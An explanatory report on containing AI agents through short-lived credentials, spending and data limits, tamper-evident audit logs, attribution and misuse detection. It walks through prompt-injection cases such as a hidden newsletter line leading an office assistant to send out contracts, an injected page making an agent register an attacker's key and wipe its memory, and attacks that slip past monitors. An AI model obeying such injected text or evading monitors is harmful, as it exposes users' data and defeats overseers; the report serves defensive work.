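In another test, an agent received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep calling tools. The agent followed the instruction, but the gateway refused all ten calls the agent attempted after the window had closed. When the only defence was a set of safety rules in the agent's own software, the agent made 20 calls after its revocation. The gateway's check worked because it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

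Heartbeats added 0.71% to the time taken by five software tasks, raising it from 19,561 to 19,700 milliseconds. Checking one call took about 6.5 milliseconds, while each model response took between 1.3 and 8.9 seconds.

Deochake works for SentinelOne, which sells security software, and tested the protocol on a single workstation. Independent tests across several data centres would be more convincing, because delays and partial failures are more common there.

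### Three conditions for the bound

The gateway's clock has to be roughly right. If it is ahead, heartbeats look older than they are and the gateway may refuse legitimate agents. A clock that is behind makes old heartbeats look fresh, and in Deochake's tests a 30-second lag stretched the window from 40 seconds to 70. Clocks that synchronise over a network normally stay within a tenth of a second, so ordinary drift isn't a serious problem. An attacker who can set the gateway's clock back is more dangerous, because the gateway would accept stale heartbeats for as long as the clock stayed wrong.

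Machines whose clocks disagree can still enforce a time limit by measuring how much time has passed. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design for supercomputers in which each machine starts a timer when it sends a heartbeat to a coordinator. If the coordinator grants more time, the machine subtracts a safety margin and stops when the rest has run out. It therefore stops before the coordinator expects it to, even if their clocks show different times. Because the machine enforces its own deadline, the agent must not be able to tamper with the timer.

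Heartbeats also give no protection if a thief steals the parent's signing key. The thief can sign new heartbeats indefinitely, even after the operator shuts down the real parent. The operator then has to send every gateway a message to stop trusting that key, which the protocol was meant to avoid. Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware. A stolen child key is less serious, because it works only with fresh heartbeats. In the test, a thief with a child key lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation, at the same time as the real child.

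Finally, somebody has to notice the fault and stop the parent, because a hijacked parent that is still running keeps producing valid heartbeats for itself and every agent below it. Deochake says that the bound excludes the time before shutdown, so it covers only the third column of the exposure table, not the 3,000 calls in the second.

Expiry of any kind may also leave some access or jobs active. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may already have created another token or started a job that no longer needs it, and the first token's expiry doesn't stop either one.

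### What short lifetimes cost

Short lifetimes make agents depend more on the issuer. If a company runs 300 copies of its office assistant with one-hour tokens, the issuer handles 300 renewals an hour. With five-minute tokens, it handles 3,600. An ordinary server can manage that rate of one a second, but each renewal also makes an agent wait. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers five-minute tokens workable if agents can finish their transactions quickly.

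Outages are a bigger concern. If the issuer goes down for ten minutes and renewals are spread evenly over the hour, about a sixth of one-hour tokens will expire during the outage. With five-minute tokens, all 300 assistants will stop. Heartbeats are stricter still, because a group of agents loses all access after 40 seconds without one. Deochake calls that unacceptable for critical work.

Occasional lost messages matter much less. Deochake simulated 100 child agents and found that when the network lost 10% of heartbeats, gateways wrongly refused 0.15% of calls. Reducing the freshness limit from 30 seconds to 10 raised this to 1.11%. Routing problems can be worse than random loss. When agents passed heartbeats on to three others chosen at random, no route from the parent ever reached about 11% of agents, and gateways refused 10.8% of calls. Passing heartbeats to five others solved this in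 the simulation.

A parent can also sign heartbeats in advance and hand them out to cover an interruption. Three spare heartbeats cut the rate of wrong refusals from 0.15% to 0.01%. But they keep working after the operator has stopped the parent, so with ten-second intervals they lengthen the revocation window by as much as 30 seconds.

Deochake argues that agents should lose access by default when heartbeats fail, because a rogue agent can do irreversible harm. This makes sense for an agent that makes payments or deletes files. But suddenly stopping an agent that passes on alarms from hospital equipment could be more dangerous than letting it keep its access, so a longer credential lifetime with narrower permissions may be safer.

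Operators can't always choose a credential's lifetime. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) notes that the tokens GitHub issues to apps last an hour. An operator who wants a shorter limit has to revoke the token online or put a proxy in front of GitHub that enforces the limit.

### Renewal keeps a hijacked agent supplied

Automatic renewal makes short lifetimes practical, but it also weakens the protection they give. A thief who has copied only a five-minute token can use it for at most five minutes. The office assistant in the email case would have received a new token every five minutes and could have kept sending contracts all day.

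Kasselman and colleagues want the issuer to repeat its start-up checks on the agent's software and machine each time it renews the credential. These checks could catch a modified program or an agent that has moved to an unknown machine. They are much less likely to catch prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still runs the approved software on the approved machine and differs only in the text it has read.

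The issuer should therefore stop renewing a credential at some point, such as when the task is finished or the employee signs out. Long tasks could also require a new approval every few hours. Each of these measures would stop a forgotten agent, and an overall time limit would also stop a hijacked agent that nobody had noticed. But frequent approvals bring back the problem of people approving requests without reading them.

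### Limits on calls, spending and records

A fixed total, with no automatic renewal, limits the harm before detection as well as after it. In the worked example, suppose the agent may make no more than 1,000 calls for one task unless a person raises the limit. It reaches that total after 200 seconds, almost seven minutes before the operator would have noticed anything. The harm stops at 1,000 calls whether the token lasts an hour or 40 seconds, and a request for a higher limit may alert the operator.

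Limiting how much data an agent can access is often more useful than limiting its calls. A limit of 200 records a day would have stopped the export of 40,000 customer records described earlier, but a limit on calls wouldn't have, because the export took a single request. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, limits the number of bytes they read and write as well as their calls. It also counts each agent's actions toward the limits of every agent above it, so an agent can't escape its limit by launching others.

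Designers can put limits in the credential itself. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives an agent a budget of protected actions instead of a deadline, though it allows both. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a token for one specific action that contains an expiry time and a maximum cost. If the action's cost has since risen above that maximum, the agent can't use the token and has to ask again.

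Spending limits have the longest record of practical use, and that record shows they fail easily. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collected 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. Some of these overruns happened because software kept retrying a failed request. Khan searched public reports for such cases, so the number doesn't measure how common they are.

Agents that share a counter can exceed their spending limit. Suppose two agents have $10 left between them. If both check the balance before either updates the counter, each can make an $8 purchase. In Khan's test of this fault, the agents exceeded the limit in all 30 runs. Three other designs each stayed within the limit in all 30 runs, including an ordinary counter that only one agent could use at a time. A credential limited to 50 calls could similarly be overused if several gateways accept it and each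 keeps its own count.

Many existing tools calculate the cost of a call only after the money is spent. The remedy is to reserve the estimated cost before each call and return whatever is left afterwards. Estimates have to be generous to be safe, and Khan's default method reserves four to six times the actual cost, which ties up a good deal of money in a prepaid account.

Parkinson and colleagues propose combining a time limit with a budget. An agent starts with few permissions and borrows more when it needs them. It might borrow permission to read a set of files for up to 60 minutes, but permission to change them for only 20. Borrowing uses up a budget that slowly refills. It uses more of the budget when the permission is more powerful, when the agent makes repeated requests, and as the agent gets closer to holding a dangerous combination of permissions. When the budget runs out, the agent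 loses every permission it has borrowed.

They illustrate this with a simulated coding agent whose user owns 48 private code repositories. A malicious instruction makes the agent request access to one of them every minute. It gets access to eight before the next becomes too expensive, and the system then asks the owner to make a single decision about 22 more. The budget runs out about ten minutes later, and the agent loses access to all eight, having held each for between 11 and 18 minutes. Parkinson and colleagues chose the settings to make the mechanism visible and don't present the simulation as an empirical result.

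A separate rule, not the budget, stopped the agent from publishing what it had read. The rule forbids any agent that has handled both untrusted text and private data from writing to a public place. An agent can copy a repository in seconds, so 11 minutes of access is more than enough to copy one. A hijacked agent can also deliberately use up the budget and block legitimate work. If a permission could cause harm that nobody can undo, Parkinson and colleagues would either forbid it or require a person to approve each use.

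## Recording which agent acted and for whom

Budgets and short lifetimes limit what a hijacked agent can do, but they don't show what it did. After the office assistant sends out the contracts, people in the company will ask who did it. That question combines five questions that have to be answered separately.

| Question | Answer in the email case | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which credential did the caller use? | The assistant's access token | Whether a thief had copied the token |
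| Which agent instance held it? | The copy that serves employee 4417 | Whether anyone had given that copy permission |
| Which principal had authorised it? | Employee 4417, who let it read her mail and send files | Whether she asked for the contracts to go out |
| Which content prompted the action? | A hidden line in a newsletter | Who should have prevented it |
| Who is responsible? | The attacker, and perhaps the company too | How to divide the blame |

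Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable Agents* that work on delegation deals with who may act, while the problem of tracing who caused an outcome across several agents remains largely unsolved.

Responsibility depends on what each party had a duty to do. The attacker wrote the instruction, but the company let the assistant send files to any address. Good records can show who approved that permission and whether an action broke a stated policy. Zhao (2026) stresses in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that they don't settle legal responsibility or what the person who approved an action understood.

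### A poor log and a good one

Suppose the company's only record of the theft is this line:

```
09:14:07  send_email  key=assistant-prod  status=ok
```

The log line shows only that someone used the key to send something. If the assistant's 300 copies share that key, the company can't identify the caller from the line, just as with the shared database key. The company also doesn't know which contracts it has lost.

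A good record of the same call might look like this:

```
{
  "time": "2026-10-05T09:14:07Z",
  "request": "req-60418",             // same number in every system's log
  "token": "t-90c1, key 9fK2...",     // credential and the key it is tied to
  "agent": "office-assistant",
  "run": "run-8812",                  // the instance that acted
  "principal": "employee-4417",
  "delegation": "employee-4417 > office-assistant",
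  "task": "summarise my inbox",       // what the employee asked for
  "model": "model-5.2",
  "prompt": "version 31",             // the operator's standing instructions
  "sources": "messages 198-203",      // what the agent had read
  "tool": "send_email",
  "arguments": "to files@example.net, 14 attachments: 41ab..., 9f2c...",
  "policy": "allowed by rule mail-7",
  "effect": "mail server delivered message 5531"
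}
```

The key and the run number identify the copy of the assistant that acted. The employee had asked only for a summary, which doesn't require sending anything. The investigator opens the six messages the copy had read before the call and finds the hidden line in message 203. The codes after "attachments" are hashes, short fingerprints of the files' contents, which identify the contracts the copy sent. The policy field shows which rule the company has to change.

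Omitting one field from a log can leave an auditor unable to answer a question about what an agent did. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a log shows that an agent called a database but omits the query and the data it returned, so an auditor can't reconstruct the call. Zhao points out that the draft standard by Kasselman and colleagues has the same gap, because its seven minimum fields include the action requested but not arguments such as an email's recipient. The draft also doesn't specify a format for the record, though a separate individual draft at the IETF proposes one.

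The log should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, changes the text and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log contains only the email that went out, nobody can tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

Records of model and prompt versions matter most when a dispute arises long after the agent acted. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* gives the hypothetical example of a customer's lawyer asking why an agent refused a loan two years earlier. The refusal is on file, but explaining it requires the model, prompt, data and policy in use that day. By then the company may have overwritten the prompt and deleted the logs. A copy of the agent's final configuration won't help if the company changed the configuration after the refusal.

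From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require certain high-risk systems to support automatic logging. Zhao notes that the Act's article on logging doesn't specify which records would settle a given question, so companies will have to work that out themselves.

### Asking the agent

Asking the assistant why it sent the contracts is the quickest way to find out, but its answer is weak evidence. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation may not match what led to the action. If the hidden line is still in the conversation, it can also influence the answer, and an attacker could include a cover story in it. The answer may still provide a lead. If the assistant mentions message 203, the investigator can open that message and check.

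Approvals recorded by the agent's own software deserve similar caution. In Zhao's teaching example, a user confirms an email in the agent's chat window, but the issuer's complete log contains no approval. The email therefore breaks the company's policy, which requires one, although the user may well have wanted to send it. If the issuer had lost its log for that period, an auditor couldn't conclude that the approval never happened. Zhao would have the auditor report the question as undecidable and name the missing record.

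### Tracing an action to the text behind it

The good record shows which messages the assistant had read, but not which one made it send the contracts. A person can check six messages, but needs a faster method if the agent has read hundreds of web pages and files. *TracLLM* (2025) looks for the passages in a model's input that led to a wrong answer, and *AttnTrace* (2025) also tests the idea on agents with malicious text planted in their memory.

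One injected instruction can cause several actions, so an investigator has to find all of them as well as the passage that contained it. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user asks it to download some software and upload it to a code repository. A hidden instruction on the download page makes the agent register an attacker's login key and later clear its own memory, in between the steps the user wanted. An investigator who notices the cleared memory also has to find the key, because the attacker can still use it.

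AgentTracer reconstructs such a sequence as follows:

1. It starts from an action that somebody has already identified as suspicious, and goes back to the user's request that preceded it.
2. It uses the agent's logged reasoning to connect each tool call with whatever prompted it, such as a web page the agent had just read.
3. It works out what the request allowed, including unstated steps such as finding a file before sending it. It then marks the calls that fall outside those limits.
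4. It follows the marked calls backwards. If they lead to content from outside, it reports that content as the source of the injection. If they don't, it doesn't blame an injection, because the agent may simply have made a mistake.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on logs of successful attacks mixed with five months of ordinary logs containing 9,000 harmless tool calls. Across 600 attacks, it found the exact line where the malicious text entered in 94.17% of cases. It recovered about 90% of the attacks' tool calls, and about 94% of the calls it reported were part of an attack. On a common set of 100 attacks, it located 94% of the entry points, while seven other methods located 40% to 76%. The researchers had to rebuild some of those methods from published descriptions, so the size of AgentTracer's lead is less certain than its own score.

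All 600 logs contained a successful attack and a known bad action, so the results don't show how often AgentTracer would wrongly identify a document as the cause when an agent had made a mistake on its own. A partial check on 100 logs without injections wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps, but the researchers didn't run the full trace on those logs. In the main test, the tool missed the right line in about one in 17 attacks, so an investigator should read the text it identifies before acting on the result.

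The method also relies on the agent's logged reasoning, which may be misleading. Yao and colleagues reduce this risk by accepting a connection only if it matches a tool call that succeeded. When they connected calls by their order in time instead, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% on another sample of 100 attacks. They also assume that the attacker can't alter the logs.

### Who should write the log

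In most agents, the harness, the program that runs the model and calls its tools, also records the agent's actions. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

Records can have gaps even without an attacker. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and left both the reply and the rejection out of its record. Dai and colleagues found that records from 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5 lacked tool calls that the model had made. The records looked complete, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because they had kept a second log outside the harness.

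Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second log when checking for alterations. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models to judge whether anyone had altered them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

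Comparing the two logs automatically worked much better. The outside log contained the messages between the harness and the model, so the comparison could find both missing and invented entries. In the strictest test, the researchers fixed their rules before making the records. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records.

The gateway and the mail server should provide these second logs for the office assistant. The gateway can record the call and the policy decision, and the mail server can record what it delivered. A hijacked assistant can't edit either log unless it also has access to those systems. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the receiving service also use its own key to sign a receipt for each call, so that the agent's owner doesn't have to trust the agent or the company running it.

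A second log can still leave doubt about who acted. In another of Zhao's examples, the agent's log contains three emails and the mail gateway's log contains four. The agent may have sent the extra email without recording it, but a person could also have used the same account. To distinguish the two, the gateway would have to record which program connected to it. Logging also has to cover every route, because an assistant that can open webmail in a browser may send files without using the company's mail gateway.

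Checking each call before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record need not slow agents much. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds in a system that did both.

### Detecting changes to a log

An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's access, can still edit the gateway's log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by linking each entry to the one before it:

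hash of an entry = H(text of the entry + hash of the previous entry)

H is a function that turns any text into a fingerprint. Even a small change to the text produces a different fingerprint. Three entries from the email case might look like this, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 8812 read message 203 | none | a41f |
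| 2 | Run 8812 searched for "contracts" | a41f | 5c90 |
| 3 | Run 8812 sent 14 files to files@example.net | 5c90 | e27b |

If the intruder changes "message 203" to "message 204" in the first entry, an auditor who recalculates the hash gets 77d2 instead of a41f. The intruder could replace the stored hash with 77d2, but the second entry would still contain a41f, so the two hashes wouldn't match. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a chain like this, and its check reports the first broken link.

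However, an intruder who can replace the whole log can recalculate all three hashes, perhaps as 77d2, 0b36 and c8e5. The new chain is consistent, so only someone who has kept the old final hash, e27b, can detect the change. The gateway should therefore regularly send its latest hash to an outside party that its administrators don't control. If it does so every five minutes, an intruder can secretly rewrite only the entries made since the last hash was sent.

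*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing such hashes on a blockchain, but notes that a trusted timestamping service may provide similar protection. If the company only keeps an append-only log on its own systems, outsiders still have to trust the company.

The gateway can also sign its entries. This prevents an intruder without the signing key from forging replacements, but not the company that holds the key. Signatures and hash chains can't reveal an event that was never logged. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out or invent content as it wrote its record, and the hash chain passed every check on all 28 false records. Booth and colleagues still list tamper-proof logging of agents' actions and intent among NIST's open questions.

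### Gaps in commercial products

On 4 July 2025, a researcher at the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without creating an audit entry. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause this by asking for a summary that didn't link to the file. A departing employee could have used this method to read confidential documents unnoticed. The researcher found the fault by accident, so ordinary users may have triggered it too.

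The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* dates the fix to 17 August 2025. According to Pistachio, another researcher had reported the problem a year earlier, and Microsoft rated it "important" but said it had no plans to tell customers. Most of the details come from Pistachio, which is one side of the dispute. If they are accurate, a missing Copilot entry from before the fix isn't evidence that nobody read a file.

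Some products lacked the logs at first. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warned that audit logs, data exports and its Compliance API didn't include activity in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. Cowork stored conversation history on users' own computers, where administrators couldn't manage or export it centrally. Anthropic advised customers who needed audit trails not to use Cowork for regulated work.

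Anthropic has since added much of what was missing, in a test version for Enterprise customers. Its *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a record of each session's prompts, responses, tool calls, timestamps and verified user. The test version leaves out Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. A company that uses several of these routes still needs its own gateway logs.

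### Attribution between organisations

A company can look up its own agent's run number, but an outside website can't. In the 2024 paper *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed identifiers that would show whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. An identifier could also lead to information about the system behind the agent and the people who developed or deployed it. If an agent made many false bookings at a hotel, the hotel could use the identifier to find out whom to contact.

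An agent could claim somebody else's identifier, so a website needs a way to check it. Web Bot Auth, a method in development at the IETF, does this with signed web requests. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a known web address. The agent signs parts of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting, and indicates where to find the key. The site fetches the key and checks the signature. This shows which operator's key signed the request, but it doesn't necessarily identify the user or the particular run. To find those, the site would have to give the operator the time and details of the request, and the operator would have to search its own logs.

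Another individual draft at the IETF would make that search easier by having each participant keep audit records and pass on the information needed to connect them. The connected records are meant to link the user's intent, the delegation, the authorization and the action. The site's search could still fail if an operator has kept no logs or refuses to share them.

Identifiers and signed requests don't help a site detect an agent that uses a stolen account. A thief can give an agent someone's password and have it operate an ordinary browser. The agent attaches no identifier and signs nothing, so the site records the account's owner as the visitor. The missing signature doesn't reveal the agent, because human visitors' browsers don't sign requests this way either. A site could require a fresh login with a security key before a payment, which may stop the thief but doesn't show whether a person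 or an agent made the attempt.

Identifiers are therefore most useful for tracing agents whose operators want to cooperate. That includes many hijacked agents, since a hijacked office assistant would keep signing its requests. The affected site could use the signature to identify the assistant's operator, who could then look for the message that hijacked the assistant.

### Privacy and retention

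The records that make attribution possible can also expose private information about the people who use agents. In the email case, the good log contains the employee's request, the messages her assistant read and the recipient of her files. A log like this covering hundreds of employees would be valuable to a thief, and managers could use it to monitor staff. An identifier that stays the same across websites could let those sites combine the data they hold about a user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals have implications for privacy and the concentration of power.

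Logs can still contain personal data when they record less text. Anthropic warns that Cowork's monitoring feed includes users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders, whichever content setting an administrator chooses. Error messages in the feed can also include part of a request.

Pseudonyms reduce the risk of tracking. The office assistant could use one random identifier for a hotel and another for an airline, and only its operator could connect either one to employee 4417. If the hotel complained, the operator could look up the employee without revealing her name. The hotel would have to rely on the operator to keep a list matching identifiers to employees and to investigate honestly, so a pseudonym gives it weak protection against a dishonest operator.

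Companies can also control who reads a log. Figuera's encrypted receipts go into a public log, but only the agent's owner can read them. An IETF draft for AI systems and robots similarly separates the right to verify a log from the right to read it. An auditor could then confirm, without reading employees' mail, that nobody had changed the entries. Publishing plain hashes can still reveal information, because someone who suspects that a hash represents a particular email address can hash that address and compare the results. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this.

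Deleting old content reduces the damage if a log leaks, but it also limits how far back an investigator can look. *aiAuthZ* describes a design that lets a company erase an entry's encrypted contents while keeping the entry and its hash, so the rest of the chain can still be verified. Anthropic's standard audit export covers the past 180 days and includes chat identifiers but not the text of the chats, which administrators have to export separately.

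Many companies could keep identifiers, policy decisions and hashes for years, but delete message text after a few months. How long they should keep the text depends on how long they usually take to discover a problem. If the company deletes its copies of the messages before it discovers that the contracts were stolen, it can still show which copy of the assistant sent them. It may not be able to show why, unless message 203 is still in the employee's inbox and matches a hash in the log.

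## Detecting misuse and deciding what to revoke

Even a complete log can help stop a theft only if a person reads it or software raises an alert. Five kinds of signal can trigger a revocation, and each suits different failures.

| Signal | Hijacked agent | Stolen credential | Dishonest user | Agent exceeding its task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call outside the task | Often | Often, since the thief's calls match no task | Rarely, since the user set the task | Often |
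| New destination after reading sensitive data | If data leaves the company | If the thief's calls pass through the gateway | If data leaves the company | Sometimes |
| Credential used from an unexpected place | No | Yes, unless the thief is on the agent's machine | No | No |
| Leaked token found by a scanner | Only if the agent published it | If the token is public | No | Only if the agent published it |
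| Canary credential used | If the attack seeks credentials | If the thief took the canary too | If the user seeks credentials | If the agent looks for another way in |

None of these methods reliably detects harm that looks like ordinary work. If a hijacked assistant marks an important message as read, the call fits the task, sends nothing outside the company and uses the right credential from the right machine.

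### Calls that don't fit the task

The employee asked for a summary of her inbox, and the assistant sent 14 files. A monitor that compares each call with the request should detect this. Meta's AlignmentCheck gives a language model the user's request and the agent's calls so far, and has it judge whether the latest call serves a goal the user didn't set. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a common test set for prompt injection. AlignmentCheck flagged 88.3% of the hijacked sessions and 3.8% of the harmless ones.

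When hijacks are rare, those rates produce mostly false alerts. If attackers hijack 20 sessions in every 1,000, the monitor raises about 18 correct alerts and 37 false ones. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, only about one alert in ten would be correct. On a second benchmark, Sonnet 5.5 did worse still, with about one correct alert in 19. Most companies would hope that far fewer than 2% of their sessions are hijacked, which would make the proportion of false alerts even higher.

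The false-alarm rate also depends on the agents' legitimate work. One simple detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions, but 39% of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. Detectors trained on examples could fail on data unlike their training set. One that counted words separated hijacked from harmless sessions almost perfectly on the benchmark used to train it, but did about as well as chance on AgentDojo. It had learned how the training data were generated, which doesn't help an operator whose agents do other work.

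AlignmentCheck can't be expected to catch a dishonest user, because the agent is pursuing the goal that user set. Google's design, described in *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), compares the request with the user's job. In the paper's example, a sales agent tries to open a confidential strategy document for someone who works only on accounts in the US Northeast. That person first has to confirm that they wanted the document, which should reveal if the agent was hijacked. They then need approval from the team that owns the document, which makes misuse harder for a dishonest user. The paper doesn't report how often the design is right.

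Some products raise these alerts too late to interrupt the activity. Microsoft flags agents that open unfamiliar resources, sign in unusually often or repeatedly try to access resources without permission. All of these detections currently run offline, after the activity, and they block nothing unless an administrator has set a policy that acts on them.

### New destinations

In the email case, the clearest sign was the address files@example.net. An operator can keep a list of approved email domains, bank accounts and websites, and raise an alert when an agent sends something anywhere else. Limiting these alerts to sessions in which the agent has already read sensitive data should reduce false alarms.

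*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) combined such lists with fake credentials and fake tools whose names openly referred to data theft. The system caught 117 of the 129 attacks that GPT-4o-mini obeyed. It raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, though the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.79%. It also caught all 125 attacks that GPT-5-mini obeyed, but another table in the paper gives that model an attack success rate of zero, so the two results evidently use different definitions of success.

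The low false-alarm rate depends on a complete list. In a real office, an employee who writes to a new supplier would trigger an alert. Formatting differences can also prevent a match. When Rassul and Rashid designed attacks to evade the system, Llama 3.3 escaped detection in 5 of 17 successful attacks because it put spaces in bank account numbers. A list doesn't help if the attacker wants the files sent to an approved address that the attacker can read.

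### Stolen and leaked tokens

If the office assistant runs in one data centre, a call made with its token from anywhere else is good evidence that the token was stolen. This evidence is weaker for agents on laptops, because laptops move around. Microsoft notes that agents can obtain tokens without the device, location and second-factor checks that help services decide whether a human login is genuine, so the operator has to record where each agent normally runs.

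A scanner may find a leaked token before a thief uses it. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, now gives its tokens a recognisable prefix and a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest. *Securing non-human identities* (Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley) explains that GitHub scans every commit for these tokens and uses the checksum to confirm that a match is real. If the token is in a public repository, Cloudflare revokes it automatically and emails the owner. For private repositories, GitHub only notifies the owner.

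Anyone who finds certain GitHub tokens can have them revoked without logging in, according to GitHub (2026). The finder submits the token itself, and GitHub revokes it permanently and tells the owner. Skipping human review is sensible here because whoever submits the token could already have used it, so the owner loses little from the revocation.

AWS, Amazon's cloud service, is more cautious. To avoid disrupting customers' production systems, it puts a leaked key under a quarantine policy that blocks some dangerous actions but leaves the key working. In *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*, the consultancy Xebia describes deliberately publishing a key. The quarantine took effect 67 seconds later, and somebody was using the key 13 seconds after that. This was a single test, but it suggests that a person reading alerts would have been too slow.

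The quarantine also left thieves able to do some damage with a stolen key, according to a security researcher in IT Brew's *DetentionDodger tool finds leaked AWS credentials* (2024). The owner therefore has to replace the key, but many owners don't. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* retested leaked secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian, which sells scanning tools, attributes this to fear of causing outages.

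Scanners don't help against a hijack, because the assistant in the email case never leaked its token.

### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a fake key or password that gives access to nothing. No legitimate task requires it, so any use suggests misuse. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a prototype that keeps real credentials in the software that runs the tools and puts only canaries in the text the model reads. The agent can still do its work, but if the model repeats a credential to an attacker, the attacker gets only a canary.

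The placement of fake credentials matters a great deal. Rassul and Rashid planted five, and none triggered an alert in their standard tests because the agents never opened the files that contained them. The fake credentials did detect attacks that specifically tried to steal credentials.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested canaries against AI agents acting as attackers. The target was a mock records service with a debugging page that leaked a real key. In an exploratory test, Ghifiardi ran one session for each of two types of decoy, placed elsewhere on the service. A 9.7-billion-parameter model ignored every decoy, read the real key and exported the records in six calls.

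For the main experiment, Ghifiardi put the canary on the debugging page itself and ran 60 sessions with a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model. The agent was told where to look and could make up to eight calls.

| Debugging page | Successful exports | Attacker revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Contains a canary | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

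Removing the page stopped every export, so adding the canary didn't measurably improve prevention. The canary let the gateway identify and cut off the attacker in 19 sessions. In the remaining session, the agent read the page but failed because it then presented a credential the service didn't recognise. An operator should therefore fix a known leak first, then add a canary to learn who is looking for it.

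Ghifiardi then tested the response time on Google Cloud, using a decoy login service as the trap. The attacking client had a valid token, so only detection could stop it. When it logged in to the decoy, an alert went to the gateway, which refused the client's next export within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The test was run only once. An earlier version of the gateway had taken 266 milliseconds.

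The last study used groups of agents. In one run, three attackers used the canary 39 to 59 seconds after reading it and immediately lost access, while the other agents kept theirs. In another, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page, used the key it found there instead and lost access. A person with a working key would have little reason to do that. For AI agents, canary use is strong evidence of a problem but doesn't prove an attack. Ghifiardi recommends reversible responses, such as the 15-minute revocation used in the tests.

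The experiments covered one mock service and two small models, and everything outside the 60-session experiment was a single run. A result of 0 successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate of about 16%. Some attackers also failed through their own mistakes. In one group run, all 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist, so their failure isn't evidence that the defence works. A stronger model might recognise a canary, or might use the permissions it already has and never need another key.

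### How much to shut down

Once an alert arrives, the operator can respond in ways that fall between doing nothing and disabling everything. The table is for a case where each employee's copy of the office assistant has its own credentials.

| Response | Speed | Side effects | Reversing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove write access | Next call, if the gateway enforces it | The copy can still read, and may leak data through a web request | Restore the rule |
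| Suspend one tool | Next call | Tasks that need the tool fail; an attacker may try another tool | Switch it back on |
| Suspend the instance | Next call at the gateway | One employee loses her assistant, perhaps halfway through a task | Resume it, or restart it without the malicious text |
| Revoke all of one copy's credentials | Depends on how each service checks tokens | That copy loses every service, including harmless ones | Issue and install new credentials |
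| Disable all 300 copies | Depends on the slowest service | Every employee loses the assistant | Restart in stages after fixing the cause |

The right choice depends more on the type of failure than on how alarming the alert looks. Suspending the instance is appropriate if it has been hijacked, but not if its credentials have been stolen. Disabling all 300 copies makes sense if they have all received the same malicious email or if their shared software is faulty.

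An operator who can't yet tell a hijack from a theft can both suspend one copy and revoke its credentials. That inconveniences one employee for an hour or so, which is usually better than waiting for a full investigation.

Partial responses are most useful when stopping the agent would be dangerous or expensive. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes narrowing an agent's permissions when ending its work entirely would cause significant loss, with notice periods that the parties agree on beforehand. In *Agent-ZTA*, Khan and Syed (2026) propose letting a suspect agent continue some work with reduced privileges in an isolated environment. They report no experiments testing their model, which assumes that something else has already detected the problem.

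### Automatic and human decisions

Suppose the 300 copies each handle ten sessions a day, or 3,000 in total. Attackers hijack one, and the monitor catches it. A person needs 15 minutes to examine an alert. Automatic suspension stops the hijack at the alert. If a person has to decide first, the hijack continues for another 15 minutes, long enough for 4,500 more calls at the earlier rate of five a second. But automatic suspension also makes each employee affected by a false alarm wait 15 minutes for someone to restore her assistant.

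| False-alarm rate | Wrongful suspensions a day | Assistant time lost | Exposure saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 45 minutes | 15 minutes |
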